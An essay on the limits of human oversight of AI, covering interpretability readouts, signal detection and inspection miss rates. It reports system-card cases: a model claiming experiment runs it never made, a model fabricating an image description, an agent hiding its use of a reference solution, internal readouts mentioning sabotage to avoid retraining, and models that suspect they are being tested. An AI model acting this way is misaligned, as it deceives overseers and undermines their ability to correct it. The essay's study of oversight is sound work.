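# How much model behavior can a human overseer verify by looking?

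## What does it mean to verify a model's behavior by looking?

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer watches an AI system, judges whether its behavior is acceptable, and steps in if it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

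Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI company's September report on two versions of one language model, gives an example of verifying behavior by looking. In a chat session, an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two candidate strategies. In its testing notes, the model wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The session had no tools for running code, so there had been no runs. Anthropic also had a readout from inside the model, produced by a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turn a language model's internal numbers into text and the text back into numbers. At the words about the runs, the NLA text included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

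People saw this finding only late in the process. Monitoring software had flagged a set of transcripts as concerning. An investigator built on Claude used the NLA to look for places where the readout differed from the model's words, and Claude then sorted the findings into clusters for human reviewers to read. Anthropic concluded that none of the clusters pointed to a significant misalignment concern, meaning a sign that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and released the model. The readouts were one input among many, and a release can depend on other things entirely. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of its capabilities. Still, before the release someone had to decide whether a few lines of text about the inside of a model were grounds for worry, which raises the question of what that person could have verified.

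### What an overseer gets to see

The simplest thing to inspect is the model's output, such as an answer, code or an essay. Many models also write reasoning text, the step-by-step working that comes before an answer. A model that works as an agent, running commands or opening files to carry out a task, also leaves an action log, a record of the steps it took. Anyone who knows the subject can at least begin to check all three.

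Other material comes from inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can present activations to a reader in several ways. A feature description is a short label for a direction or unit inside the model that researchers treat as representing one concept. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. NLA text describes a single activation in ordinary English. "Interpretability output" covers all of these and anything else researchers produce to show a person how a model reached its behavior. The attraction of NLA text is that anybody can read it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the NLA, describes the outputs of the older tools as complex objects that trained researchers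 must interpret carefully.

### Three claims a reader might verify

A person looking at this material might want to verify that an answer is right, that an explanation is faithful, or that the model will behave well in general. Each is usually harder to verify than the one before.

Whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the model, so a checker can compare the answer with those facts. To find out whether the second game strategy beats the first, someone can run both. Checking may be slow or require rare expertise, and a long mathematical proof can take specialists longer to check than almost anything else a model produces. The statement about test runs is even easier to disprove, since the transcript alone shows that the model had no means of running anything.

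An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the behavior. That cause is a process inside the model, so a reader can examine it only through some further explanation. In the browser game example, the transcript proves that no runs took place, but not that the model represented its own sentence as an invention while writing it. The NLA text adds that second claim, which distinguishes a knowing falsehood from a careless one.

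Anthropic makes much the same distinction. NLAs sometimes confabulate, producing false claims as if they were read from the model. One NLA attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch such an error by checking the original text, but there is no comparable source for checking an invented statement about the model's reasoning. The company's researchers therefore look for themes across many readouts and try to confirm their findings by independent methods.

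Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, contains a harder example. In a simulated session, an investigator asked the model whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and wrote that it would not sabotage anything. The NLA text for those same words included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warned against taking this as the model's stance, because the whole conversation was about the model's autonomy and an NLA may pick up such associations from the topic alone. A reader could not tell from the readout alone whether it reflected a hidden intention or only the subject of the conversation.

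A correct answer also doesn't show that the model's account of its work can be trusted. In another transcript from the June card, a coding agent found the finished reference solution in the project's version history, drew on it, and didn't mention it in the final report. A reviewer who checked only the code could have approved it without learning where it came from.

There is also a mathematical limit on how faithful a readable explanation can be. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that, leaving aside small terms, comes to this:

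prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The error term is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the right output. Complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If the task is complex and the model is good at it, the error term is small and the explanation has to be long. People can read and remember only so much, so an explanation can be too long for a person to interpret. The theorem rules out a readable text that explains everything such a model does. It still allows a short, accurate explanation of one decision, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application. Any summary an overseer reads has gaps, and the summary doesn't reliably show where they are.

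The claim that a model will behave well in general covers situations nobody has looked at. Even if an overseer confirmed every answer and explanation in a set of transcripts, the next prompt could still produce new behavior. Test transcripts may also be unrepresentative. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs in the NLA text that the model suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. These figures share the weaknesses of NLA text, but if they are even roughly right, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in ordinary use than it appears to be.

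In one case in the June card, the model began to continue a harmful document, stopped, and declined to go on, while NLA text on its words repeatedly framed the request as a test. Anthropic could not determine whether the suspicion had contributed to the refusal. The general claim therefore has the same problem as faithfulness, because the overseer can't tell how much a refusal counts for without knowing why the model refused. Anthropic concedes in the September card that a sufficiently clever model hiding its intentions or capabilities might fool the assessment.

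### The four steps of a catch

Whichever claim is being checked, an overseer catches a fault only if four things happen in order: the fault appears in the material shown, and the overseer looks at that part, recognizes it as a fault, and acts. This is a simplified version of the scheme in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly, and are able to intervene.

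Each step can fail on its own. In the browser game case, the NLA investigation covered only transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so the people investigating never saw faults in unflagged ones. A reader may also recognize a fault but lack the authority, time or willingness to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

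The probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces 100 faulty transcripts. The fault shows in 80% of them, which leaves 80. The overseer looks at the relevant passage in half of those, which leaves 40, recognizes the fault in 70% of these, which leaves 28, and acts on 90% of what is left. The result is about 25 catches:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

Three faults in four get through, even though no single step looks disastrous. Multiplying the figures does not assume that the steps are independent, because each figure is a share of the cases that survived the previous step. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so it matters a good deal which step the overseer works to improve. Acting on every recognized fault would raise the number of faults caught only from 25 to 28. Perfect recognition would raise it to 36, and looking at every relevant passage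 would double it to about 50.

### Hits, false alarms and where to draw the line

The chain counts only missed faults, so an overseer who reported everything would score perfectly but be useless, because somebody has to deal with each report. A fair description of a checker must include false alarms as well as missed faults. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, has terms for both.

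Take 100 items, 10 of them faulty. The share of faulty items is the prevalence, here 10%. A reader judges every item, with these (again invented) results:

| | Reader reports a fault | Reader passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Sound items | 9 false alarms | 81 correct passes | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reader reports, 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reader wrongly reports, 9 out of 90, or 10%. When an experimenter puts every fault on the page and makes the reader judge each item, the hit rate mostly measures recognition and provides little information about the first two steps of the chain.

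Two further quantities lie behind these rates. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reader can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reader wants before reporting a fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to people who accept or reject AI recommendations, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

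d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the reader in the table, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.4. A positive c means that the reader leans toward passing items. The formulas assume that the evidence from sound items and the evidence from faulty items follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centers. A detector with a d′ of zero cannot distinguish signal from noise at all (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). A reader who finds all 10 faults has a hit rate of 1, which makes z infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, which gives a rate of 10.5 out of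 11.

A more suspicious reader of the same 100 items might score 9 hits and 27 false alarms. The rates are then 90% and 30%, d′ is again about 1.8, and c is about −0.4. The two readers distinguish faulty from sound items equally well, but the second needs less evidence to call an item faulty. As a result, the first judged 88 items correctly and the second 72. Someone who passed all 100 items without opening them would get 90 right, more than either reader. Equal accuracy can also mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people working with different AI tools can reach identical accuracy with different evidence thresholds, and so make different kinds of errors.

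An organization should choose between the two readers based on how much harm each kind of error does. The suspicious reader misses two fewer faults but raises 18 more false alarms, so that reader is the better choice if a miss does more harm than nine false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states the general rule as a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the item is faulty divided by its probability if the item is sound. The best threshold is the ratio of sound to faulty items, multiplied by what is at stake in judging a sound item and divided by what is at stake in judging a faulty one. With 90 sound items, 10 faulty ones and equal stakes, the reader should report a fault only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the item is faulty as if it is sound.

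Outsiders have trouble judging an organization's verdicts when it doesn't state the criterion it applied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the biological-risk tests in Anthropic's November system card. The scores had gone up, but Anthropic judged that they had not crossed its next threshold, and Mowshowitz wanted to know how high a score would have crossed it.

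### Verifying and feeling that one understands

A reader can finish an explanation feeling strongly that they understand the model without having verified anything. Verification shows up in the two-by-two table as more hits or fewer false alarms on items whose true status somebody knows independently, and a sense of understanding doesn't count toward either. Gaube and colleagues note that explanations and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

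A practical test is whether the reader's verdict would have been different if the item had been different. Readers of fluent text have trouble telling, because a confabulated explanation can be as clear as an accurate one. The June card describes a session in which Claude Mythos 5 was asked about an image, but the file held only a placeholder. The model described the picture in detail and gave no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic found NLA text on those words that repeatedly described the model as fabricating. A person with only the reply would have formed a clear idea of the picture, and rereading the reply more carefully would have made that idea clearer.

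## How much can a person take in and hold in mind at once?

To recognize a fault, an overseer has to read the passage that contains it and often connect it with something in an earlier passage. Psychologists have measured both abilities for decades, mostly with material unrelated to AI, such as word lists, bar graphs and chest scans. Their results give rough upper limits on what even a careful reader of transcripts or attribution graphs can do.

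### Reading speed

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, according to Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Non-fiction is slower because its words are longer. Most adults read it at 175 to 300 words a minute. *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension at no more than 800, which required experimenters to show the words one at a time in the same spot so that readers didn't have to move their eyes.

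Reading a 5,000-word reasoning text once, just to follow it, takes 21 minutes at the average speed. An overseer who compares it with a log, or works out whether one step follows from another, needs longer.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares many kinds of human behavior on one scale, in bits per second. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister described this rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

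Their main example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

People take in information slowly even when the time they spend responding isn't counted. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who inspected it for about 5.5 seconds took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them took in 4.9 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second.

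The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The same paper lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognizing objects at 30 to 50. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested and cites an older estimate of about 40 bits per second for conscious processing. Applying the typist's formula to Brysbaert's reading speed of 238 words a minute gives about 20. These estimates differ by a factor of four or five, which is small compared with the factor of a hundred million between the information rates of the senses and behavior.

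The rate covers only information that changes the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person can remove per second, given a set of possible actions. Pressing a different key counts, and pressing the same key harder does not. By this measure, a reviewer who studies a transcript for an hour and then approves it has produced at most one bit. If 10% of transcripts are faulty, even a perfect verdict carries less than half a bit on average:

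−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47

At 10 bits per second, a person could deliver about 21 such verdicts every second. Nobody reviews transcripts that fast, so something else must limit the pace, presumably the time it takes to read the evidence and put it together. Dividing the number of bits in a transcript by ten therefore doesn't tell us how many seconds a person needs to check it.

### Working memory and chunks

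Working memory is the small store of information a person holds in mind while using it. In 1956, George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items at once. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argues that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that later experiments point to a limit of three to five chunks, averaging about four.

A chunk is a group of concepts linked strongly to each other and much more weakly to whatever else the person has in mind. Cowan's example is the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". Most people can't repeat back twelve separate letters, but someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

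Expertise helps mainly by making chunks larger. People can ordinarily repeat back about nine binary digits. In the 1950s the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers, and could then repeat back about 40. He was still holding no more than a dozen chunks, but each stood for several digits. Similarly, an experienced programmer can probably take in a familiar loop as one chunk where a beginner sees a dozen symbols. Experience may help less with a model's internal features, since few people have years of practice with them.

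The limit of four applies under narrow conditions. Experimenters see it when they prevent people from grouping or rehearsing items. Cowan excludes tasks in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can then look again at items they have forgotten. An overseer usually has the text on the screen, so the limit does not cap the number of facts a transcript may contain.

Cowan also leaves out tasks in which people store and process items at the same time, since these leave less room for storage. In one such task, people compare each new item with the one a fixed number of places earlier, and they find this difficult even at three places. Following an action log is similar, because the reader has to keep track of which files exist and what the agent has changed while judging each new step. Someone reading a log may therefore be able to hold fewer than four items in mind.

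Psychologists still disagree about how many items a person can hold in mind at once. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing a four-unit model with a seven-unit model. The dispute matters little for an overseer, because a log of 40 unfamiliar steps exceeds either limit.

The kind of error people make when working memory is full probably matters more than how much it can hold. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word from each list. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose one from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each belonged. An overseer with the same problem might remember that an agent deleted a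 file and ran the tests, but not which it did first. The order matters if the file was a failing test, because deleting it before the run would let the agent report that all tests passed.

### How many variables fit into one judgment?

Relational complexity theory, which *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* summarizes, measures a decision's difficulty by how many entities a person must relate at once to make it. Most two-year-olds can relate two, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

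In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues looked for the limit on how many variables adults can process at once, using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, that is a two-way interaction. If that difference in strength also depends on whether the cakes are iced, the interaction is three-way, and if all of this changes between rich and low-fat cakes, it is four-way. A person can't understand the interaction by considering one variable at a time, because the effect of each depends on the others.

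In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), thirty academic staff and graduate students saw bar graphs of interactions and had to complete verbal descriptions to match them. All had experience of interpreting such data. To separate complexity from quantity, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two two-way interactions that used about as many words and bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and a typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way problems, the participants did no better than chance.

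That participant at least noticed the difficulty. Halford considered it more serious when an overloaded worker falls back on a simplified version of the task, leaves something out and makes the wrong decision. An overseer who did this would still reach a verdict, which might look the same as one that took everything into account.

A later experiment gives percentages for three and four variables. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 86 students a similar task and kept the text and graphs on screen until they answered. Each problem had four answer options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts of students who solved both, one or neither of the two problems of each kind.

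| Problem | Variables to relate at once | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate two-way interactions | 2 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 3 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two separate three-way interactions | 3 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 4 | 72% | 65 seconds |

In the second and third rows, length and structure seem to affect performance differently. Students who faced two three-way interactions instead of one took 16 seconds longer but were just as accurate. When they had to relate four variables instead of three, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the students solved the longer problems later, after more practice. Du and Sun also had some students complete analogies as a warm-up, while others only judged ready-made ones. The students who completed analogies solved the four-way problems about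 10 seconds faster but were not measurably more accurate.

If this limit also applies to explanations of AI systems, shortening an explanation saves the reader time but doesn't necessarily make it easier to judge, because a single sentence can describe a five-way interaction. This is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's proof, which assumes that shortness is necessary but not sufficient for a person to interpret an explanation. Applying Halford's results to AI is still an inference, since the participants read about cakes and similar everyday topics. But inexperience doesn't explain the limit, because they were used to this kind of data and did no better than chance with five variables.

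In the retraining conversation from Anthropic's June system card, the NLA text seemed to contradict what the model said about sabotage. To interpret the mismatch, a reader had to consider the model's words, the NLA text, the influence of the conversation's topic on that text, and the NLA's tendency to confabulate. Whether the model suspected a test would be a fifth consideration. A reader can examine some of these separately but eventually has to consider them together, because how much weight the NLA text deserves depends on the topic and the chance of confabulation.

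### Looking at something without seeing it

Readers can also miss a large, simple fault in plain view when they are looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watching a ball game often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search a chest scan for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, which was big, irregular and black, into five slices of the scan. Only four radiologists reported the gorilla, a miss rate of 83%, though with so few participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. Wolfe recounts the experiment in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) and stresses that these were not bad radiologists.

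Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, so the result does not give a miss rate for nodules. But radiologists are supposed to report unexpected findings, such as a broken rib on a scan for lung cancer, and overseers have the same duty. Someone searching a transcript for signs of sabotage may miss an invented test run, because looking for one kind of fault can make others harder to notice.

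Eye tracking shows that such misses happen in different ways. Wolfe describes three standard types of error among radiologists. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second, and in a decision error, the person examines it at length but still doesn't report it. Researchers traditionally found the three about equally common in flat images. When radiologists scroll through stacks of slices, search errors appear to make up a larger share, and Wolfe suggests that people may overestimate how much of the stack they have examined. Readers of a long transcript also see only one part at a time, so they may make the same mistake.

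People overestimate how much they take in, even at a single glance. Zheng and Meister point out that the eye resolves much less detail and color a few degrees from the center of gaze. A reader can test this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to name the letters on either side. The whole scene still seems sharp and colorful because people can look at any part of it whenever they want.

Change blindness is a related failure in which people do not notice a difference between two views. To notice it, they have to remember the detail that changed while looking at the second view. An overseer who reads two versions of a file one after the other runs this risk. A program that highlights every changed line removes most of this risk, but the overseer still has to judge whether each change is acceptable.

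### What notes, diagrams and tools relieve

One objection to all of these limits is that overseers, unlike participants in a memory experiment, can take notes, draw diagrams, search the text and run software such as the highlighting program. *Regulating Memory Use* makes a similar point about everyday tasks, in which people can usually decide how much to keep in mind, whereas in most laboratory tests they are told to remember as much as possible.

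Taking notes largely solves the problem of storage. Someone who writes down the order of an agent's steps no longer has to remember it, and can avoid the mix-ups that Oberauer found. Notes help less when the hard part is working out how things relate to each other. Du and Sun's students had all the material in front of them and still answered more than a quarter of the four-way problems wrong.

People reduce that difficulty in two ways, which *Planning Following Stroke* calls segmentation and conceptual chunking. Segmentation means splitting a task into smaller parts and doing them one after another. In another of Du and Sun's experiments, 220 students ordered four letters from comparisons such as B < G, without taking notes, and got about 95% right. That task also involved four items, but a person can build the order step by step. Many checks of a model's work can be split in the same way.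 For example, to reject the claim about test runs in the browser game session, a reader needs only the claim and the fact that the session had no tools for running code.

Segmentation is harder when a fault lies in a combination of steps and nobody knows which combination. A log of 20 steps contains 190 pairs of steps, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. At 10 seconds each, a reader would need about half an hour to check the pairs, more than three hours for the groups of three and more than 13 hours for the groups of four. Notes make each comparison easier but do not reduce the number. Experts avoid most of this work by knowing which combinations are likely to matter, but they can then miss what they do not expect, as the radiologists did.

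Conceptual chunking means treating several related things as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, but a driver can read it from a single pointer on a dial. That is enough to know the current speed, but not to work out how it would change if the same distance took longer, because the pointer doesn't show the relation between distance and time.

Diagrams of a model's internals depend heavily on chunking. An attribution graph can contain far more features than anyone can relate at once, so researchers group similar features under one label. If a group is labeled "checks the user's request", a reader can follow how it connects to the rest of the graph without considering each feature in it. But if one of those features responds to something else and drives the behavior, the label hides the fault. The reader could inspect the group's features, but *Planning Following Stroke* notes that people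 tend to use the simplest representation that will complete the task. A plausible label gives them little reason to look further.

Software can also relate the variables itself. A statistics program can compute a five-way interaction, although no participant in Halford's study could reliably read one from a graph. The user can check the data and the method, and test the program on cases with known answers. The user can then have good reason to accept the result without grasping the whole pattern, but that reason comes from the checks and tests, not from looking at the graph.

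## How often do trained inspectors miss what they are looking for?

Inspectors miss even the faults they are looking for, not just unexpected things like the gorilla that radiologists overlooked on a chest scan. Researchers have studied how often this happens since the early twentieth century, mostly in factory, aircraft and bridge inspections. Fewer studies cover people reading for errors, which is closer to an overseer's work, and some of those found that readers caught a much smaller share of the errors.

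### Search, then decision

Inspection researchers commonly model the job as a search followed by a decision. The inspector moves from place to place until something looks odd, then examines it and judges whether it is a fault. A fault can slip through at either step:

hit rate = share of faults located × share of located faults reported

These are the looking and recognizing steps in the chain that leads to a catch. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* reports that, across 11 data sets, the model's predictions of hits and false alarms correlated with the actual figures at above 0.8 in all but one case. The paper also identifies search as the part of inspection most likely to fail.

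Inspectors miss defects partly because people see detail only near the center of gaze, so they have to search one small area at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) adds that a larger area lowers the chance of detection if the search time stays the same. Inspectors stop when they feel they have looked thoroughly enough, and nothing alerts them to the places they skipped. Deciding whether a spot is a defect is easier in one respect, because by then the inspector knows where to look and usually has a standard to compare it with.

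Most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, a range that See and colleagues take from a 1975 book by Drury and Fox. For very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the error rate can fall to about one in a thousand, according to a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. Some of an overseer's checks may be nearly that simple, such as whether a session had a tool for running code, but judging whether a 5,000-word reasoning text supports its conclusion is clearly more complex.

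### Parts for nuclear weapons

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports an unusually large experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They missed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones.

According to See's slides describing the plan for the experiment (*Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, 2014), each inspector had inspected parts on the job for at least a year and trained for the experiment until reaching 90% accuracy. The parts were small foil tabs from components critical to detonation and safety. Defects included tears, creases and fingerprints. Some were matters of degree; a fold in the foil, for example, was acceptable up to a certain size. Inspectors took about a minute per tab.

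With the two average rates, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.4 and a criterion, c, of about −0.3, which means the inspectors leaned toward rejecting. The invented reader introduced earlier, with 70% hits and 10% false alarms, would have missed twice as many defects but had a higher d′, about 1.8. The inspectors' 85% hit rate was therefore due in good part to their willingness to reject. See compares that rate with an industry average of 80% and notes that the extra hits came with a scrap rate not typical of visual inspection.

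Accuracy also varied widely by type of defect, from about 10% for some types to 90% for others in See's preliminary results. The same inspectors would have had a different average accuracy with a different mix of defects. Sending the parts they felt unsure about to a second inspector did not prove an effective or efficient way to raise accuracy.

### Cracks in an aircraft

The FAA's researchers measured search and decision separately. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks, most of them on a Boeing 737 kept for testing. In one task, they examined metal panels with cracks of known length extending from under the rivet heads. The panels had 117 cracks and 382 sites where a report would have been a false alarm.

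The inspectors found an average of 46% of the cracks, a figure calculated from the published counts. The worst found 19% and the best 66%. (One inspector mostly marked cracked rivets without counting the cracks at each, but leaving that person out raises the average only to 48%.) False alarms were rare, at about 3% of the sound sites, although individual inspectors raised anywhere from 2 to 40. The FAA cautions that many cracks in the study were smaller than airlines and manufacturers expect anyone to detect, so the figures don't measure how safe the aircraft would be. Inspectors also often meant a report as a request for an instrument check, which makes a false alarm less serious than it sounds.

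To separate the two steps, the researchers went through video of 11 of the inspectors. If someone paused at a rivet and moved their head or flashlight for another view, the researchers counted the rivet as located. By this measure the inspectors located 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets, or 52% on average. Once they had stopped at one, they reported it 84% of the time:

0.52 × 0.84 ≈ 0.44

With perfect decisions, the average inspector would have gone from 44% to 52%. Perfect search would have brought the figure to 84%.

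However, the video may exaggerate how often search fails. An inspector who looked briefly at a crack before moving on would count as having failed to locate it, whereas in Wolfe's scheme for radiologists this is a recognition error. Someone reading a transcript can likewise look at a false sentence without stopping, and making them cover more text would not fix that.

Two of the inspectors had almost the same hit rate, but the first found 73 cracks and made 40 false calls, while the second found 69 and made 2. On the video, both reported every cracked rivet they paused at. The first also reported every sound rivet they paused at, so the closer look did not help them tell sound rivets from cracked ones, whereas the second correctly dismissed all the sound ones. An organization that counted only the cracks found would rate the first inspector slightly higher.

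The inspectors' ranking also changed from task to task. The inspector who found the fewest cracks in the panels tied for the most flaws found on the aircraft itself, with 34 of the 64 listed. The FAA suggests that the cracks in the panels did not look the way that inspector expected. The inspector who found the most cracks in the panels found 10 of the flaws on the aircraft, the fewest of any inspector. This inspector disliked uncomfortable positions and tended to view the aircraft from farther away. In a third task, 11 inspectors checked 98 small metal clips inside the fuselage, 24 of them cracked. On average, they found 70% of the cracked clips and wrongly reported 4% of the sound ones. Their results on this task did not correlate with their results on the panels.

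Knowing where to look helped a great deal. Eleven of the twelve inspectors found a matching pair of cracks on the left and right sides of the aircraft, and several had predicted cracks in such trouble spots before looking. But it could also narrow their attention. One inspector used a magnifying glass to search for a crack he was sure was there, and missed a clearly visible inch-and-a-half crack three inches above where he was looking.

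An obvious fault could have the same effect. Everyone reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three people reported another visible crack about five inches away. Some may have seen the crack and not reported it because the repair would replace the frame anyway. One said, "There's no sense in looking around here any more". An overseer who finds one serious fault in a transcript might reasonably stop there if they only need to decide whether to reject it. But if developers use the report as a list of things to fix, stopping early leaves the other faults in place.

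Written instructions were of limited help. Only five of the twelve inspectors reported a crack that was exactly where a diagram on their job card showed it, though other parts of the aircraft partly hid it. Some inspectors glanced at the card before starting and never looked at it again. One inspector who found the crack credited the diagram.

### Cracks in a bridge

Bridge inspectors do somewhat better on average than the aircraft inspectors did on the panels, but their results vary just as widely. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues built a mock highway bridge at Purdue University, with 70 cracks in its painted steel, for *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019). They had 30 working inspectors examine it from a lift. The inspectors took a little over four hours and found 65% of the cracks on average, with individual scores from 31% to 86%.

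The inspectors also made an average of 90 false calls each, ranging from 14 to 268. With 46 real cracks found, only about one report in three was correct. Inspectors who reported more false cracks did not find more real ones, so different criteria for reporting a crack can't alone explain the large differences in false calls.

The detection rate rose with crack length, from 46% for cracks of half an inch to an inch to 91% for those over five inches. However, 23 of the 30 inspectors found the smallest crack, which was half an inch long at a rivet hole, and nobody found a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld. The aircraft results show more strongly that size is an unreliable guide. Crack length predicted detection fairly well on the uniform panels but explained very little across the varied structures of the whole plane. A fault's location and surroundings can matter more than its size, which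 casts doubt on the assumption that a reader who may miss small lapses in a transcript will surely notice a serious one.

Detection depends even more on how much of the fault is visible. When 11 inspectors first examined the mock bridge from the ground, as they would on a routine visit, they found 4% of the cracks, some of which the steel hid from below. On unpainted steel, where rust had spread over the cracks, 11 inspectors working from the lift found 11%, and six of them found none. Campbell and colleagues dropped both tests partway through the study. More careful inspection from the ground would not have revealed the cracks hidden by the steel, and an overseer likewise cannot see a faulty step that the transcript leaves out.

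Experience and aptitude tests appear to be poor predictors of how well someone inspects. In the bridge study, the chance of finding a crack was very slightly lower for each additional year of experience. It was about 4 percentage points higher for an additional hour of inspection, if the published effect per minute holds over that range. The aircraft study found better results among people with long careers in aviation, but this is weak evidence because it had only 12 inspectors. See and colleagues summarize research on airport baggage screening that covered more than 1,000 security officers at ten airports. In any reasonably large sample, tests of vision, spatial reasoning and general intelligence, alone or combined, explained no more than 4% of the differences in accuracy. Campbell and colleagues recommend making inspectors pass a practical test on known cracks, which seems right.

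### Errors in scientific papers

Peer reviewers look for flaws in an account of work they did not watch, which is closer to an overseer's position than inspecting a rivet is. To measure how well reviewers do, researchers insert errors into a paper and send it out for review.

In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number. One group didn't know it was part of a study and did no better or worse than the others, so the low score doesn't seem to come from reviewers treating the exercise as artificial.

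A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only small effects.

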